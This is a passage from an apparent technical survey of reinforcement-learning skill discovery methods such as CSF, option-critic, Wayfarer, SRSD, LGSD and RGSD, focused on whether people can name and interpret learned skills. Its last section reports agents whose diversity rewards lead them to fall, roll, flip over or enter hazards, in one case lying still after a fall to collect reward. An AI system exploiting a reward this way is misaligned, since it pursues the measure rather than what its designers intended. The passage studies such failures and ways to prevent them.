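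Another experiment restricted the ant to a fixed set of 3, 5, 10, 29, 100 or 500 codes, instead of drawing new ones throughout training. With small sets, R² fell and the ant covered less ground. This fits the theorem, which requires at least one more code than the state has dimensions, or 30 for the ant, so the sets of 3, 5, 10 and 29 are too small. However, the network also has less to learn from when the ant explores less, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop in R² comes directly from having too few codes.

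The number of features also mattered. Reizinger and colleagues tried between 2 and 40 on the ant and found that the linear match broke down when there were far fewer features than state variables, though the skills still transferred well to a new task. Zheng and colleagues used two features for the ant in their own experiments, so the theorem does not cover CSF's usual set-up. The compass-like codes that are easiest to read therefore come from a different version of the method than the one guaranteed to give a linear map.

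### Recovering the map from two labelled movements

Take a robot whose whole state is its position on a floor, measured in metres forward and metres to the left. CSF has learned two features, with axes rotated 30 degrees from forward and sideways:

| True movement | Change in feature 1 | Change in feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre forward | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 1 metre left | −0.50 | 0.87 |

The code (1, 0) makes the robot move 30 degrees to the right of forward. "Forward" would be a misleading name for this code, and "right" would be more misleading because it is off by 60 degrees.

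The person doesn't know the table at first but can fill it in from two labelled recordings. They record the robot moving one metre forward, label the recording "forward" and read off the change in features, (0.87, 0.50). A recording labelled "left" gives (−0.50, 0.87). These two pairs are the columns of the matrix A, so the table is now complete. To send the robot diagonally forward and left, they add 0.71 of each column to get the code (0.26, 0.97). They can also interpret a code that nobody has run. For example, (0, 1) corresponds to 0.50 metres forward and 0.87 metres left, or 60 degrees to the left of forward.

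If we knew the map was a rotation, one recording would be enough to find the angle. The other recording shows whether the map also includes a reflection, in which case moving left would have given (0.50, −0.87). *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024), which contains the theorem that Reizinger and colleagues adapt, proves that rotations and reflections are the only possibilities when the features always have length 1. CSF's features can have other lengths, so A may also stretch and skew the axes. Two recordings are still enough if the movements aren't along the same line, because A has four unknown entries and each recording supplies two numbers.

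Two labels cover every code on the circle, which is much less labeling than DIAYN needs, since a person has to watch each of its skills separately. The ant would need at least 29 recordings, each changing its state in a new direction, and more if the measurements are noisy.

The names this procedure produces describe physical quantities. With 29 features, one code might combine some forward movement, a slight bend of one knee and a slower turn of the body. A person could describe this combination exactly and still have no everyday word for it. Words such as "limping" or "careful" describe patterns over many steps, often in relation to other objects, which a linear map of a single step's change cannot represent. People have to supply these categories, as well as the labels for the movements.

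The map also doesn't show what the policy will achieve. A robot facing a wall may receive the code for "forward" and not move. The theorem assumes a policy that is already diverse and applies only to the features learned from it. It doesn't cover DIAYN's numbered skills, because DIAYN's discriminator doesn't use a dot product with the code, so labelling a few of those skills doesn't guarantee anything about the rest.

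## Option-critic and Wayfarer: options learned from reward and from the environment's structure

DIAYN and CSF hold one skill code for a whole run, so we can't infer a skill's purpose from when it stops. An option has its own stopping rule. If a robot's option always ends at a doorway, for example, it is probably a way of getting to doorways. The option-critic learns options and their stopping rules from the task reward. Wayfarer, a game-playing agent from 2026, instead derives its options from how the states of its environment connect.

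### Learning when to stop from reward

In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) train the options' policies and stopping rules together with the meta-controller. The designer chooses only the number of options, and any option may start in any state. Each policy learns to increase the reward for the whole task, so no option has a goal of its own.

The stopping rule depends on two estimates. Q(s,o) is the reward the agent can expect from state s if it continues with option o, and V(s) is the reward it can expect if it chooses an option afresh. The difference,

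A(s,o) = Q(s,o) − V(s),

is the advantage of continuing. Training changes the option's probability of stopping in the opposite direction to A. Suppose a robot arm has just closed its gripper on a cup. Continuing to grasp is worth 0.6 and choosing afresh is worth 0.9, because the arm could now lift the cup. The advantage is −0.3, so the grasping option becomes more likely to stop there.

### Why options shrink or take over

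This rule has a flaw when the meta-controller always picks the best option. V(s) is then the highest Q value, so no option can have a positive advantage. If two options are worth 0.800 and 0.795, their advantages are 0 and −0.005. Liu and Jing (2026) point out in *When Do Options Help?* that training can then only raise the probability of stopping. Nothing in the task counteracts this, because an agent that chooses a new action at every step can solve any such task equally well.

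Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, trained the option-critic on Atari games and found that the probability of an option stopping at each step rose quickly to 100%. Each option then lasts a single step, so there is no extended behaviour to name.

Klissarov and colleagues report that the opposite failure sometimes occurs, where a single option runs throughout every episode, and that a general remedy for both failures is still missing. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) traces this second failure to the same stopping rule, which suppresses a weaker option before the agent has explored it properly. VIC's learned distribution over codes collapsed in a similar way. The only accurate name for an option that runs from start to finish is the name of the task.

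### Charging for each switch

The usual remedy is a *deliberation cost*, η, a penalty the agent receives whenever an option stops. Training then uses A + η in place of A. With η = 0.01, the two options above score 0.010 and 0.005, so both become less likely to stop. An option tends to stop only where an alternative is better by more than 0.01. Bacon and colleagues had already added this margin as a practical fix, and Harb and colleagues derived it from the idea that making decisions takes effort.

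Harb and colleagues examined the effect in Amidar, a game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. Without the cost, the options stopped at every step, but with it they lasted for long stretches and stopped at certain intersections, where the agent had to choose a direction. A person can therefore see when the agent makes decisions. They argue that longer options are also easier to interpret because one option number summarises many actions, but they don't name the individual options.

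The cost is also hard to set, because its effect depends on the size of the rewards. In the game Hero, the agent scored 2,625 without a cost and 20,100 with a cost of 0.02. In a variant that also counted future switching costs, a cost of 0.005 reduced the score to zero.

Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, measured how long options last under several kinds of cost. Their agents had four options and had to reach a goal in a small grid of four connected rooms:

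| Cost of stopping | Average steps per option | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 26.6 |
| Fixed at 0.005 | 1.73 | 33.0 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 2.33 | 30.2 |
| Falls the longer an option has run | 27.28 | 68.7 |
| Based on the lead over the best alternative | 2.99 | 19.1 |

The longest options came with by far the longest routes, so length alone is a poor measure of an option's quality. The last row shows the new method, which penalises stopping more heavily when the current option is clearly the best. It gave the shortest routes, but its options lasted only three steps on average, which is seldom enough to cross a room. Ammoura and colleagues state that their results are not evidence that the options took on distinct meanings.

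### What the options specialised in

Bacon and colleagues describe specialised options in three environments. In the four-rooms environment, options were more likely to stop near doorways. In Pinball, where the agent steers a ball through a maze, one option was consistently active near the goal. In the submarine game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one for sequences that included the up button and the other for sequences that included the down button.

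"Stops near doorways" describes where an option ends, "active near the goal" describes when the meta-controller picks it, and "presses up" describes the actions it takes. None of these descriptions is enough to fully predict what the option would do from an unfamiliar state. The Pinball option, for example, might steer towards the target or just towards that corner of the maze. Bacon and colleagues call the Seaquest options easy to interpret, but they don't give similar descriptions of the eight options used in their main Atari experiments.

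Liu and Jing found a further reason for caution in the four rooms, where they calculated the best actions in every state and checked each option against them. A typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of states. The policy commits almost completely to the first action that looks good and then rarely tries another.

Adding options did not make the individual options better. With eight options, each was still wrong in 59% of states on average, but the share of states in which *every* option was wrong fell from 59% to 4%, so the options compensated for one another's errors. Going from one option to eight cut the expected number of steps to the goal from about 963 to 117. When Liu and Jing forced every option to stop after each step, the number still fell to 122, so the improvement did not come from options that run for several steps. A single option trained with some random actions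 needed only 37 steps.

This matters for naming because an observer mostly sees an option in the states where the meta-controller chose it, so a name that fits those states may be wrong in most of the others. Liu and Jing's detailed evidence comes from one small grid with the original, rather extreme settings, but their neural-network versions in continuous rooms also failed with one option until they added exploration.

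### Options from slowly changing features

The option-critic has little to learn from when rewards are rare. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) avoids this problem with Wayfarer, which bases its options on features of experience that change slowly as the agent moves.

To find such features, the method treats states as points and connects those that follow one another. The *graph Laplacian* is the matrix L = D − W, where W holds the strength of each connection and D holds the total connection strength for each state. For a feature u, which gives every state a number, the product u·Lu adds up the squared changes in u across all the connections. The features that keep this sum low are the Laplacian's smoothest *eigenfunctions*. The smoothest one has the same value in every state and is useless for choosing a direction, so Wayfarer discards it.

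In a corridor of four cells, the next two are:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Total squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | −0.65 | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Feature B | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Wayfarer trains two options for each feature, one rewarded for raising it and one for lowering it. In the corridor, raising A means going right and lowering A means going left. Raising B means going to an end, and lowering B means going to the middle. All four options are simple to name because of the corridor's shape. If the environment were two rooms joined by a doorway, the slowest feature would be nearly constant inside each room and change mostly at the door, so its two options would move the agent between the rooms.

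Wayfarer learns six features from the game's images and discards the constant one. It gets ten options from the remaining five. Its meta-controller learns from the game's score when to use an option and when to use one of the 18 ordinary joystick actions. Each option has a fixed 20% chance of stopping at each step, whereas the option-critic learns when to stop its options. Wayfarer's options therefore last five steps on average, or about a third of a second of play.

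### Removing rotations, traffic and timers

A simpler objective requires only a *set* of smooth features at right angles to one another, so a network could satisfy it without finding A and B. Adding A and B and dividing by √2 gives the values −0.11, −0.54, −0.16 and 0.82. Subtracting B from A and dividing by √2 gives a second mixture. The two mixtures have the same combined total as the originals, 2.59, but "raise this mixture" has no simple description. The same freedom to rotate leaves the compass directions of METRA's codes undetermined.

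Wayfarer's objective removes that freedom by putting the features in order. Each feature has to be at right angles to the ones before it, and training treats those earlier features as fixed when it adjusts the later one. Feature A can therefore become as smooth as possible regardless of B, and B becomes the smoothest pattern at right angles to A. Lintunen and Machado cite a proof that the true eigenfunctions are the only stable result.

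Two ambiguities remain. First, reversing the sign of a feature leaves it just as smooth, so "raise A" may mean right in one training run and left in the next, though this only swaps the two options in a pair. Second, in a perfectly square room, the left–right feature, the up–down feature and any mixture of them are equally smooth, so DIAYN's tie between left/right and top/bottom returns. A room of 4 by 6 cells has no such tie, and its slowest feature runs along the longer side.

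Slow features can also be unrelated to what the agent does. A countdown timer changes slowly whatever the player does, so an option might collect reward just because time passes. Wayfarer counters this by also training its image encoder to predict, from two images a few steps apart, the first action the agent took between them. The player's position helps with this prediction and a timer doesn't, so training favours features that the agent can influence.

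In Freeway, the player crosses a busy road and can only move up or down. Adding the extra task changed the slowest feature from following the two slowest cars to following the player's vertical position, so its two options should be close to "go up" and "go down". The filter is incomplete, however. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of linked rooms full of traps, the features also responded to enemy skulls and parts of the on-screen display.

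### What Wayfarer's options did

The best evidence that these options can be named comes from Montezuma's Revenge. Lintunen and Machado took a copy of the agent after 0.4% of its training, when it had seen only the first room, and ran two of its options in other rooms without further learning. Option 9 moved right and down the ladder from several starting points, and did the same in the next room. Option 8 moved left, using any ropes it met. In an unseen room, it again moved left, and it moved toward ropes and a pole that looked like one. Both options also avoided skulls in rooms the agent had never entered.

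This is close to a proper test of a name, because "moves left, using ropes" still described the option in rooms that weren't used to train it. But Lintunen and Machado picked two of the ten options, and they don't report how often either behaved as described. They also watched the options in the new rooms, so nobody had to predict the behaviour from the name alone. They call this evidence, and their examples from other games, anecdotal.

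The Wayfarer paper describes three options from the first 20% of training in Pitfall!, a jungle game. One runs left and crosses a deadly puddle. Another runs right, jumps over holes and climbs back out whenever it falls in. The third travels underground. The descriptions are clear and the behaviour is difficult, but Wayfarer never achieved a positive score in the game. In Private Eye, a detective game, a single option finds its way through streets, parks and secret passages for almost two minutes.

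The researchers switched off the random stopping to film the examples from Pitfall! and Private Eye. During normal play, the meta-controller chooses again after a third of a second on average, so "crosses the puddle" describes what an option would do if left running. A supervisor who saw the agent select that option couldn't assume the agent would reach the other side.

Wayfarer's options help it play. Lintunen and Machado compared it with a version without options on ten hard Atari games, with three runs per game and 100 million frames per run. They scaled the scores so that random play is 0 and a human reference is 1. The options multiplied the median score by 2.51, the mean by 1.21, and the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results, by 1.44. These figures don't show whether the options are interpretable, because an option that nobody could name might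 help just as much.

### Names that expire

Wayfarer keeps updating its features as it plays, and the options' rewards change with them. Suppose the agent is in a room four cells wide and has explored only three rows of it. The slowest feature varies from side to side, and a person might name its options "go left" and "go right". If the agent then finds that the room has ten rows, the slowest feature will vary from top to bottom instead. The option that went right will learn to go up or down but keep its number.

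The Private Eye option, which belongs to the slowest feature, began with random movements and then covered more and more of the map. By 6% of training, it led to a gun that the player needs for the case. Reaching the gun with single actions takes about 600 correct decisions. An accurate early label, such as "wanders near the start", would have become badly misleading. Lintunen and Machado count these changes among the biggest difficulties in learning an option's value, because a behaviour that once earned reward may no longer be available through the same option. People who name options face a similar difficulty, since they would need to date each name and check it again after further training.

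The agent also relies on its options less over time. In one run of Montezuma's Revenge, it preferred options soon after it discovered a new room and shifted to single joystick actions as the room became familiar. Lintunen and Machado interpret this as the agent turning what it learned through options into a finer policy. If so, someone who tracked the agent's decisions through its options would miss many of them in the rooms it knows best.

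One way to keep an option's meaning stable is to store its goal. The method in *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) creates a new option when the agent comes across something unusually novel, and saves the parts of the image that account for the novelty. The option has reached its goal when the same parts of a new image match the saved ones, whatever the rest of the screen looks like. This target stays the same even if the policy improves with practice. The researchers can draw boxes around the relevant parts of the image, so a person can see the target directly, but they still have to work out what the boxed parts mean in the game.

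### Codes inside a frozen sequence model

Another way is to finish learning the codes before the agent starts on its task. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, begin with recordings of agents that visit coloured cells in a set order, either on a grid or as a simulated ant. The recordings contain no rewards and no labels for the current subgoal. A sequence model, built much like a language model, learns to predict each agent's next action. The researchers then freeze it and train a second network that steers its internal activity with a code z:

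zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁.

z̃ₜ is a newly proposed code, and βₜ is a switch between 0 and 1 that keeps the old code at 0 and replaces it with the new one at 1. Once reinforcement learning begins, only the policy that picks the codes keeps learning, so this training can't change what a code does to the model.

Freezing the sequence model was essential. When the researchers trained both networks together, the system usually switched once at the beginning and then kept the same code, much like an option-critic in which one option dominates. With the frozen model, the switch stayed near 0 for long stretches and jumped to almost 1 when the recorded agent moved on to a new subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues call the match essentially perfect, although the system received no labels showing where one subgoal ended and the next began.

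The codes matched the subgoals much less well. To find a code for "go to blue", Kobayashi and colleagues ran the ant with random codes and kept those that were active when it reached the blue cell and no other. They then forced these codes on the ant partway through runs in new layouts. The ant reached blue in 36% of runs, compared with 23% without the intervention. When they tried to send the ant straight from one coloured cell to another in an order that never appeared in training, the intervention raised success from 10% to 24%. They consider the gains significant because the codes came from noisy sampling in other layouts. The codes do steer the ant toward the intended cell, but not reliably enough for the label "go to blue" to predict where it will go.

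## Human labels and language models as sources of names

Kobayashi and colleagues searched after training for codes that fitted a name, with limited success. Another approach uses names during training, rewarding the agent for behaviour that fits them. The names can come from people who label short clips, from a language model that describes the agent's state, or from recorded motions that already have titles.

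### Labels built into the code

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, ask a person to sort behaviour into categories while the agent is still learning. Their method, Semantically Relevant Skill Discovery (SRSD), works as follows:

1. The agent explores without labels. It earns reward for skills that a network can tell apart and for reaching unfamiliar states.
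2. At regular intervals, the system shows a person segments of behaviour, each 25 steps long. The person puts each segment in a category, such as "running", or marks it "irrelevant".
3. A label predictor learns to give the same labels. It scores every step for every category, adds up the scores over the segment and turns the totals into probabilities.
4. The agent earns an extra reward when the predictor recognises the category that the current code asks for. This reward counts for more as labels accumulate.

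Part of the code is reserved for the label. For the simulated robots, each code had 32 numbers. The last four stood for the four wanted categories, with a 1 for the chosen category and 0 for the rest. The other 28 were random and selected a variant within the category. To get a backflip, a person sets the backflip entry to 1, without watching 50 skills first. Reserving an equal share of the codes for each category also keeps the agent from practising only the easiest one.

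The extra reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the requested category. Suppose the predictor gives a step a score of 2 for "backflip" and 0 for each of the other three categories and "irrelevant". The probability of "backflip" is e²/(e² + 4), or 65%, and the reward is −0.43. If all five scores were equal, the probability would be 20% and the reward −1.61.

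With SRSD, the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and do backflips, and a two-legged walker learned to walk and run. But each name covers a family of skills, and the other 28 numbers have no assigned meaning, so a person who wants a low, slow backflip still has to try different codes and watch the results.

### Why labels scale better than comparisons

Earlier human-in-the-loop methods mostly had a person choose the better of two segments. Hussonnois and colleagues prove that such comparisons become less useful as the number of categories grows, while labels do not lose usefulness. Let C be the number of categories, including "irrelevant", and p the probability that a random segment is irrelevant. The proof assumes that the wanted categories are equally common.

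A label tells the system about a wanted category whenever the segment isn't irrelevant, which has probability 1 − p. For a comparison, the system first has to pick a category. The answer is informative only if one segment belongs to that category and the other doesn't. A random segment belongs to it with probability q = (1 − p)/(C − 1), so the comparison is informative with probability q(1 − q). If half of all segments are irrelevant, the results are:

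| Wanted categories | Informative labels | Informative comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 50% | 10.9% |
| 16 | 50% | 3.0% |

The proof counts only pairs in which the first segment is the one that belongs to the category. Counting both orders would double the last column but not change the trend. With more categories, each category also gets fewer labels. With 16 wanted categories, 1,400 labels would include 700 informative ones, or about 44 per category. The same number of comparisons would give about 42 informative answers, or fewer than three per category.

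An experiment in a simulated circular room supports the proof. The wanted behaviours were trips to 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 marked sectors. A method that learns from comparisons covered the sectors much less well once there were four or more, while SRSD covered them fairly evenly at every number tested.

The proposition shows that 1 − p doesn't depend on the number of categories, but 1 − p can still be tiny. Only 15% of randomly drawn segments from the quadruped and 2% from the hopper fitted any wanted category. At 2%, 1,400 labels would yield 28 useful ones. SRSD therefore uses its own predictor to choose what the person sees. It sorts the segments by predicted category, drops those predicted to be irrelevant and takes equal numbers from each remaining category. This raised the useful share above 50% for every robot, and to 79% for the walker. However, if the predictor misclassifies an early, clumsy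 backflip as irrelevant, the person never sees it and can't correct the error.

### Who gave the labels

A program gave nearly all the labels in these experiments, using the reward functions of standard tasks such as running forwards. The more of a task's reward a segment earned, the more likely the program was to give it that task's label. Hussonnois and colleagues tried budgets of 40, 100, 400 and 1,400 labels. Fewer labels made the skills worse at the tasks, but even 40 gave better results than a method without human guidance. When more than half of the labels were wrong, performance fell sharply unless the agent received further training on each task.

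The same task rewards produced the labels and measured the results. The experiments therefore show that SRSD can use consistent labels, but provide little evidence about whether people would supply them.

Hussonnois and colleagues used human labels in only one trial, and they gave those labels themselves. They labelled 400 segments in 12 sessions, which took about 20 minutes in total, or three seconds per label. The task was the circular room with four categories, and each segment appeared as a still picture of a path. The resulting skills looked much like those from simulated labels, although the two sets of labels disagreed 30% of the time. They attribute the disagreement partly to chance but mainly to paths that ended just outside a sector, which the program rejected and the human labellers often accepted.

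This suggests that sorting simple paths is quick and that SRSD tolerates some disagreement about boundaries. It isn't evidence that outsiders can name skills, because the authors knew which four sectors they wanted, and a sector has a much clearer edge than "running" or "limping". The 30% compares people with a formula, so it doesn't measure how often two people would agree. The trial also didn't test whether a label predicts what a skill will do next. The labelling interface lets people add their own categories, which would be a natural starting point for a test with outsiders.

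Labels can be even simpler if the aim is only to steer the agent. *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that rate each segment as good, neutral or bad. These labels guide the agent's exploration but don't name its skills.

### Language Guided Skill Discovery

A language model can describe far more states than a person has time to label. Rho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, use these descriptions to decide which states count as different. Their method (LGSD) keeps the reward from LSD and METRA, (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z, but replaces distance in space or time with a distance between sentences:

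1. A fixed rule writes out the state in words, for example by listing the robot's coordinates.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, receives this text with a prompt from the user and returns a short description.
3. Another network turns each description into a vector. The distance between two states is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so identical descriptions have a distance of 0.
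4. Training limits how far the features φ can move in one step to this distance.

One prompt was meant to keep the ant in the northern half of a plane. It instructed the language model to report the ant's position when the ant was in the north, and otherwise to say only that the ant was in the southern area. An ant moving around the south therefore gets the same description at every step, so its features can't change and it gets no reward. In the north, each new position changes the description and can earn reward.

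This measure isn't a true distance, because a detour can be shorter than the direct route. If three descriptions have vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the direct distance from the first to the last is 1, but the two shorter steps add up to only 0.59. Rho and colleagues solve this by applying the limit only to consecutive states. They prove that this implies a consistent distance between any two states, which is the smallest total along a path connecting them.

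After training, a user can also select a skill with a sentence. While the agent practises, another network learns to predict the current code from a description of the current state. Given "The object is located at [0.3, 0.2]", this network returns a code. With METRA, the user would need to supply a complete goal state, including the gripper's position. However, the description-to-code network is trained to minimise squared error, so if two very different codes lead to the same description, it tends to return their average, which may produce a different behaviour.

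### What the language model contributed

Rho and colleagues trained the ant with four prompts, one for each compass direction, and ran 150 random codes for each. The ant mostly stayed in the intended half of the plane. A robot arm trained with similar prompts pushed a cube into the intended half of a table, but its skills didn't cover all of that half.

In a harder test, the arm started as far from the cube as possible. The prompt asked for the distance between the gripper and the cube until the cube moved, then for the cube's position. Across 200 random LGSD skills, the arm moved the cube 0.5 metres on average, five times as far as with the best of five other methods. With DIAYN, the cube didn't move at all. But the comparison favours LGSD, because its prompt singled out the cube, while the other methods received the full state with no hint about which part mattered.

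The researchers also described six target positions for the cube in words, and plots show the arm pushing it to each one. In two navigation tasks, a higher-level controller learned faster and earned more reward with LGSD's ant skills than with the other methods' skills. Rho and colleagues suggest that LGSD's skills concentrate on changes in position, while the other methods treat all 39 numbers in the ant's state alike.

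These results depend on turning states into text, which requires exact coordinates for the robot and the cube that a simulator provides but a camera doesn't. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) point out this limitation in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*. Their method can instead compare camera images with written descriptions of wanted and unwanted behaviour.

The prompts also contain most of the meaning. The prompt for the ant defines "southern" as a y-coordinate below 0, so the language model only has to apply a threshold, which one line of code could do. The name is reliable because a person defined it. In another example, the arm was given four objects and learned to move only the edible ones, a banana and a can of meat. This makes better use of the language model, because no rule about coordinates could express "edible". But Rho and colleagues present the example as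 an illustration and don't measure how reliably the method works.

Each description also covers a single moment, so it can capture "the cube is on the left" but not "limping" or "pushing gently", which span several moments. Rho and colleagues suggest giving the model whole trajectories in future work.

### Example motions that fix the meaning

A person can demonstrate side-stepping without being able to write a rule for it. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (RGSD) starts from 20 recordings of human movement that cover walking, running, side-stepping, moving backwards and punching, with titles such as "walk backwards" and "uppercut left".

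Before the simulated humanoid starts moving, an encoder learns to map each moment of a recording to a 16-dimensional unit vector. Training pulls vectors from the same clip together and pushes those from different clips apart. After training, the vectors within each clip were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99998 to the clip's mean direction. That mean direction becomes the clip's code, z_m.

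The agent then practises with DIAYN's reward. Because the encoder no longer changes for the clips' codes, this reward amounts to

constant + κ μ(s)·z_m,

where μ(s) is the encoder's direction for the current state and κ is a fixed positive number. It is highest when the humanoid is in a state from the clip. In ordinary DIAYN, the discriminator adapts to whatever the policy happens to do. Here the clip settles the meaning first, and the policy has to match it. About 70% of practice uses the clips' codes. The rest uses random directions, so that the agent also learns behaviour that isn't in the recordings.

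The humanoid's policy outputs 69 numbers at every step. Neither DIAYN nor METRA produced anything close to the recorded motions, but RGSD reproduced them. RGSD matched the recorded body positions more closely than Meta-Motivo, an imitation-based method, for four of the five types of movement. Meta-Motivo's movements scored as more natural for four of the five in a statistical comparison with the recordings.

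The researchers also tested codes near those of the clips, typically about 30 degrees away in the main test. Codes near the side-stepping clip still produced side-steps, but with different amounts of turning, and codes near a punch sent the fist towards different targets. Sampling more widely, at about 47 degrees for three of the clips, added variety and kept the basic style. A title therefore covers a region of codes, but most codes lie outside these regions. With 20 well-separated clips, a random direction in 16 dimensions is typically more than 60 degrees from the nearest clip's code.

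The best test of the names was a task in which the humanoid had to reach random goals in a 20-by-20-metre arena while side-stepping or moving backwards. A controller chose the codes and was rewarded for approaching the goal and for staying close to the code of the requested style. When a goal appeared in front of the humanoid, RGSD took a long detour to keep moving backwards. Meta-Motivo moved backwards only when the goal was behind it, and CALM, another imitation method, ended up running forwards. The recordings of these two styles contain no turns, so RGSD had to discover the turns itself. "Moves backwards" therefore still described RGSD's behaviour in situations that the recordings didn't cover. However, the reward encouraged the controller to keep to the style, and nobody had to predict a movement from its title.

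The RGSD paper also describes an attempt to build the method on METRA, but METRA can't easily represent a repeated movement. Its total reward depends on the difference between the first and last states. "Walking" names a repeated pattern, and a full cycle of it ends in the pose it started from, so the total reward is zero if the state describes only the body.

RGSD's skill names also can't yet be combined. A code halfway between "walk" and "punch" doesn't necessarily produce a humanoid that punches while it walks, and the paper leaves this kind of blending to future work.

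### Names before, during and after training

RGSD has names for its skills before training begins, and SRSD collects them during training. Skills can also get names during training without anyone labelling segments, if the demonstrations come with instructions. *LISA* (Garg, Vaidyanath and colleagues, 2022) trains one network to turn an instruction and recent observations into a code from a limited list. A second network has to reproduce the demonstrated actions from the code and the observations. It doesn't see the instruction, so the code has to carry any information that the instruction adds to the observations.

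Garg and colleagues then counted which words occurred with each code. Code 14 was associated with words about closing a drawer. When they ran this code for entire episodes from various starting positions, the robot arm closed the drawer with a high success rate. This is a better check than the word count alone, because a code can occur with a word without causing the behaviour. Combining the codes was harder. On 15 new instructions that joined several steps, the system succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 13% for a version without skill codes.

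Language can shape skills without naming them. In *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) use GPT-4 to divide demonstrations of household tasks into segments of up to five actions and describe each segment. Their method, LAST, merges the segments into longer, numbered skills. Five skills appeared in all three training runs, and the researchers named them by looking at examples, calling one "take from open receptacle". This consistency suggests that the skills reflect something in the tasks, but the names are still the researchers' interpretations. Fu and colleagues also warn that mistakes in GPT-4's descriptions could affect the final skills.

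*RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) starts with an agent that has already learned many behaviours without labels, and uses language only when someone requests a behaviour. A video model turns a request such as "do lunges" into an imagined clip. The system replaces each imagined frame with the most similar real one from the agent's past experience, then averages the learned features of those states to get a code for the behaviour. This takes about 25 seconds and requires no further training.

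Sikchi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of human judges, citing research in which such models agreed with people up to 79.3% of the time. Across 25 requests with five runs each, GPT-4o chose their method's result over that of a basic comparison method 83.2% of the time. These choices show only that one behaviour fitted the request better than the other, and both may have fitted badly.

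The imagined video lets a person check how the system interpreted the request before the agent moves. It also improves the results. When the researchers instead trained a network to map language directly to codes, a simulated walker's win rate fell from 91.4% to 65.7%. Some failures are visible in the intermediate steps. The video may show the wrong movement, or the system may match a frame by its background or confuse the walker's head with its similar-looking legs.

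| Method | When the name arrives | Where the meaning comes from | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGSD | Before | Titled recordings | Measured style with goals in new places |
| LGSD | Before, in the prompt; a sentence selects a skill afterwards | Rules in the prompt and a language model | Plotted where the agents and the cube went |
| SRSD | During | Labelled segments | Used task rewards, plus one trial with the authors |
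| LISA | During | Instructions attached to demonstrations | Ran one code for whole episodes |
| LAST | After, with language guiding training | The researchers' reading of examples | Counted the actions in each skill |
| RLZero | After | A video imagined from a sentence | Asked a language model to compare results |

Names given before training have the most influence on what the agent learns. They also protect against the kind of drift that affected Wayfarer's options, because RGSD's codes for its clips stay fixed while the policy improves. But people can only name behaviours in advance if they have thought of them. Labels given during training let a person respond to behaviours the agent discovers, though a label's exact meaning can shift while the predictor is still learning. Names given after training can use any words but don't change the skills, so there may be no skill that fits. RLZero,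 like DIAYN's matching method, returns a code even when no skill fits.

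## Keeping discovered skills away from unwanted behaviour

Labels and prompts let people ask for the skills they want. For a robot that could break itself or hurt someone, it may matter more that no skill code produces certain behaviour at all. Diversity objectives make this difficult because they often reward the behaviour people most want to exclude.

### Why falls and hazards earn reward

Under DIAYN's reward, a fallen robot can earn more than a walking one. If two of 50 skills walk forwards in much the same way, each earns about 3.22 per step, while a skill earns up to 3.91 if it is the only one that lies on its back. Falling over is also easy to learn, and the robot can then collect the reward by lying still. Ending up in a pit can also earn a high reward if only one skill does it, because the location then identifies the skill.

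LSD and METRA reward distance instead. They don't favour falls as such, but they reward safe and damaging ways of travelling alike. In *Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a four-legged robot trained with METRA moved mainly by rolling. In a test by Yang and colleagues, a simulated cheetah trained with METRA from camera images flipped over in more than 70% of episodes. Luan and colleagues marked off a northern wedge covering a quarter of the ant's plane. About 20% of the squares that METRA's skills visited were inside the wedge, roughly what an agent would score if it ignored the boundary.

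### Three places to put a rule

A designer can act on the reward, on the policy's expected behaviour or on the list of codes:

| Rule | How it works | What it would guarantee if training were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the reward | Unwanted steps earn less | Only that unwanted steps are less profitable; the agent may still take them |
| Constraint on expected cost | The policy must keep a predicted total below a limit | The average cost stays within the limit under every code |
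| Removal from the menu | Nobody can select the code any more | That code never runs; the others are unaffected |

DoDont, HaSD and COLLIE change the reward, while URSA combines a constraint with a menu. *Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints* (2023) uses a constraint that doesn't require defining what is dangerous. Every skill has to visit much the same states as an expert did in recorded demonstrations, and the skills are trained to be as diverse as that limit allows.

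### Weighting the reward by example

DoDont, the method by Kim and colleagues, learns its weight from videos:

1. A person collects some videos of wanted behaviour and some of unwanted behaviour. The videos don't need to include the robot's actions or any rewards.
2. A classifier p̂(s,s′) receives pairs of consecutive moments. It learns to output 1 for pairs from the wanted videos and 0 for pairs from the unwanted ones, and then stays fixed.
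3. The agent practises with METRA's reward multiplied by the classifier's output, p̂(s,s′)(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.

A step that moves the features one unit along the code therefore gets a reward equal to the classifier's output for that step, such as 0.9 or 0.1. Kim and colleagues initially used p̂ to limit how far the features could move in one step. This took effect slowly because the features had to adapt before the reward changed.

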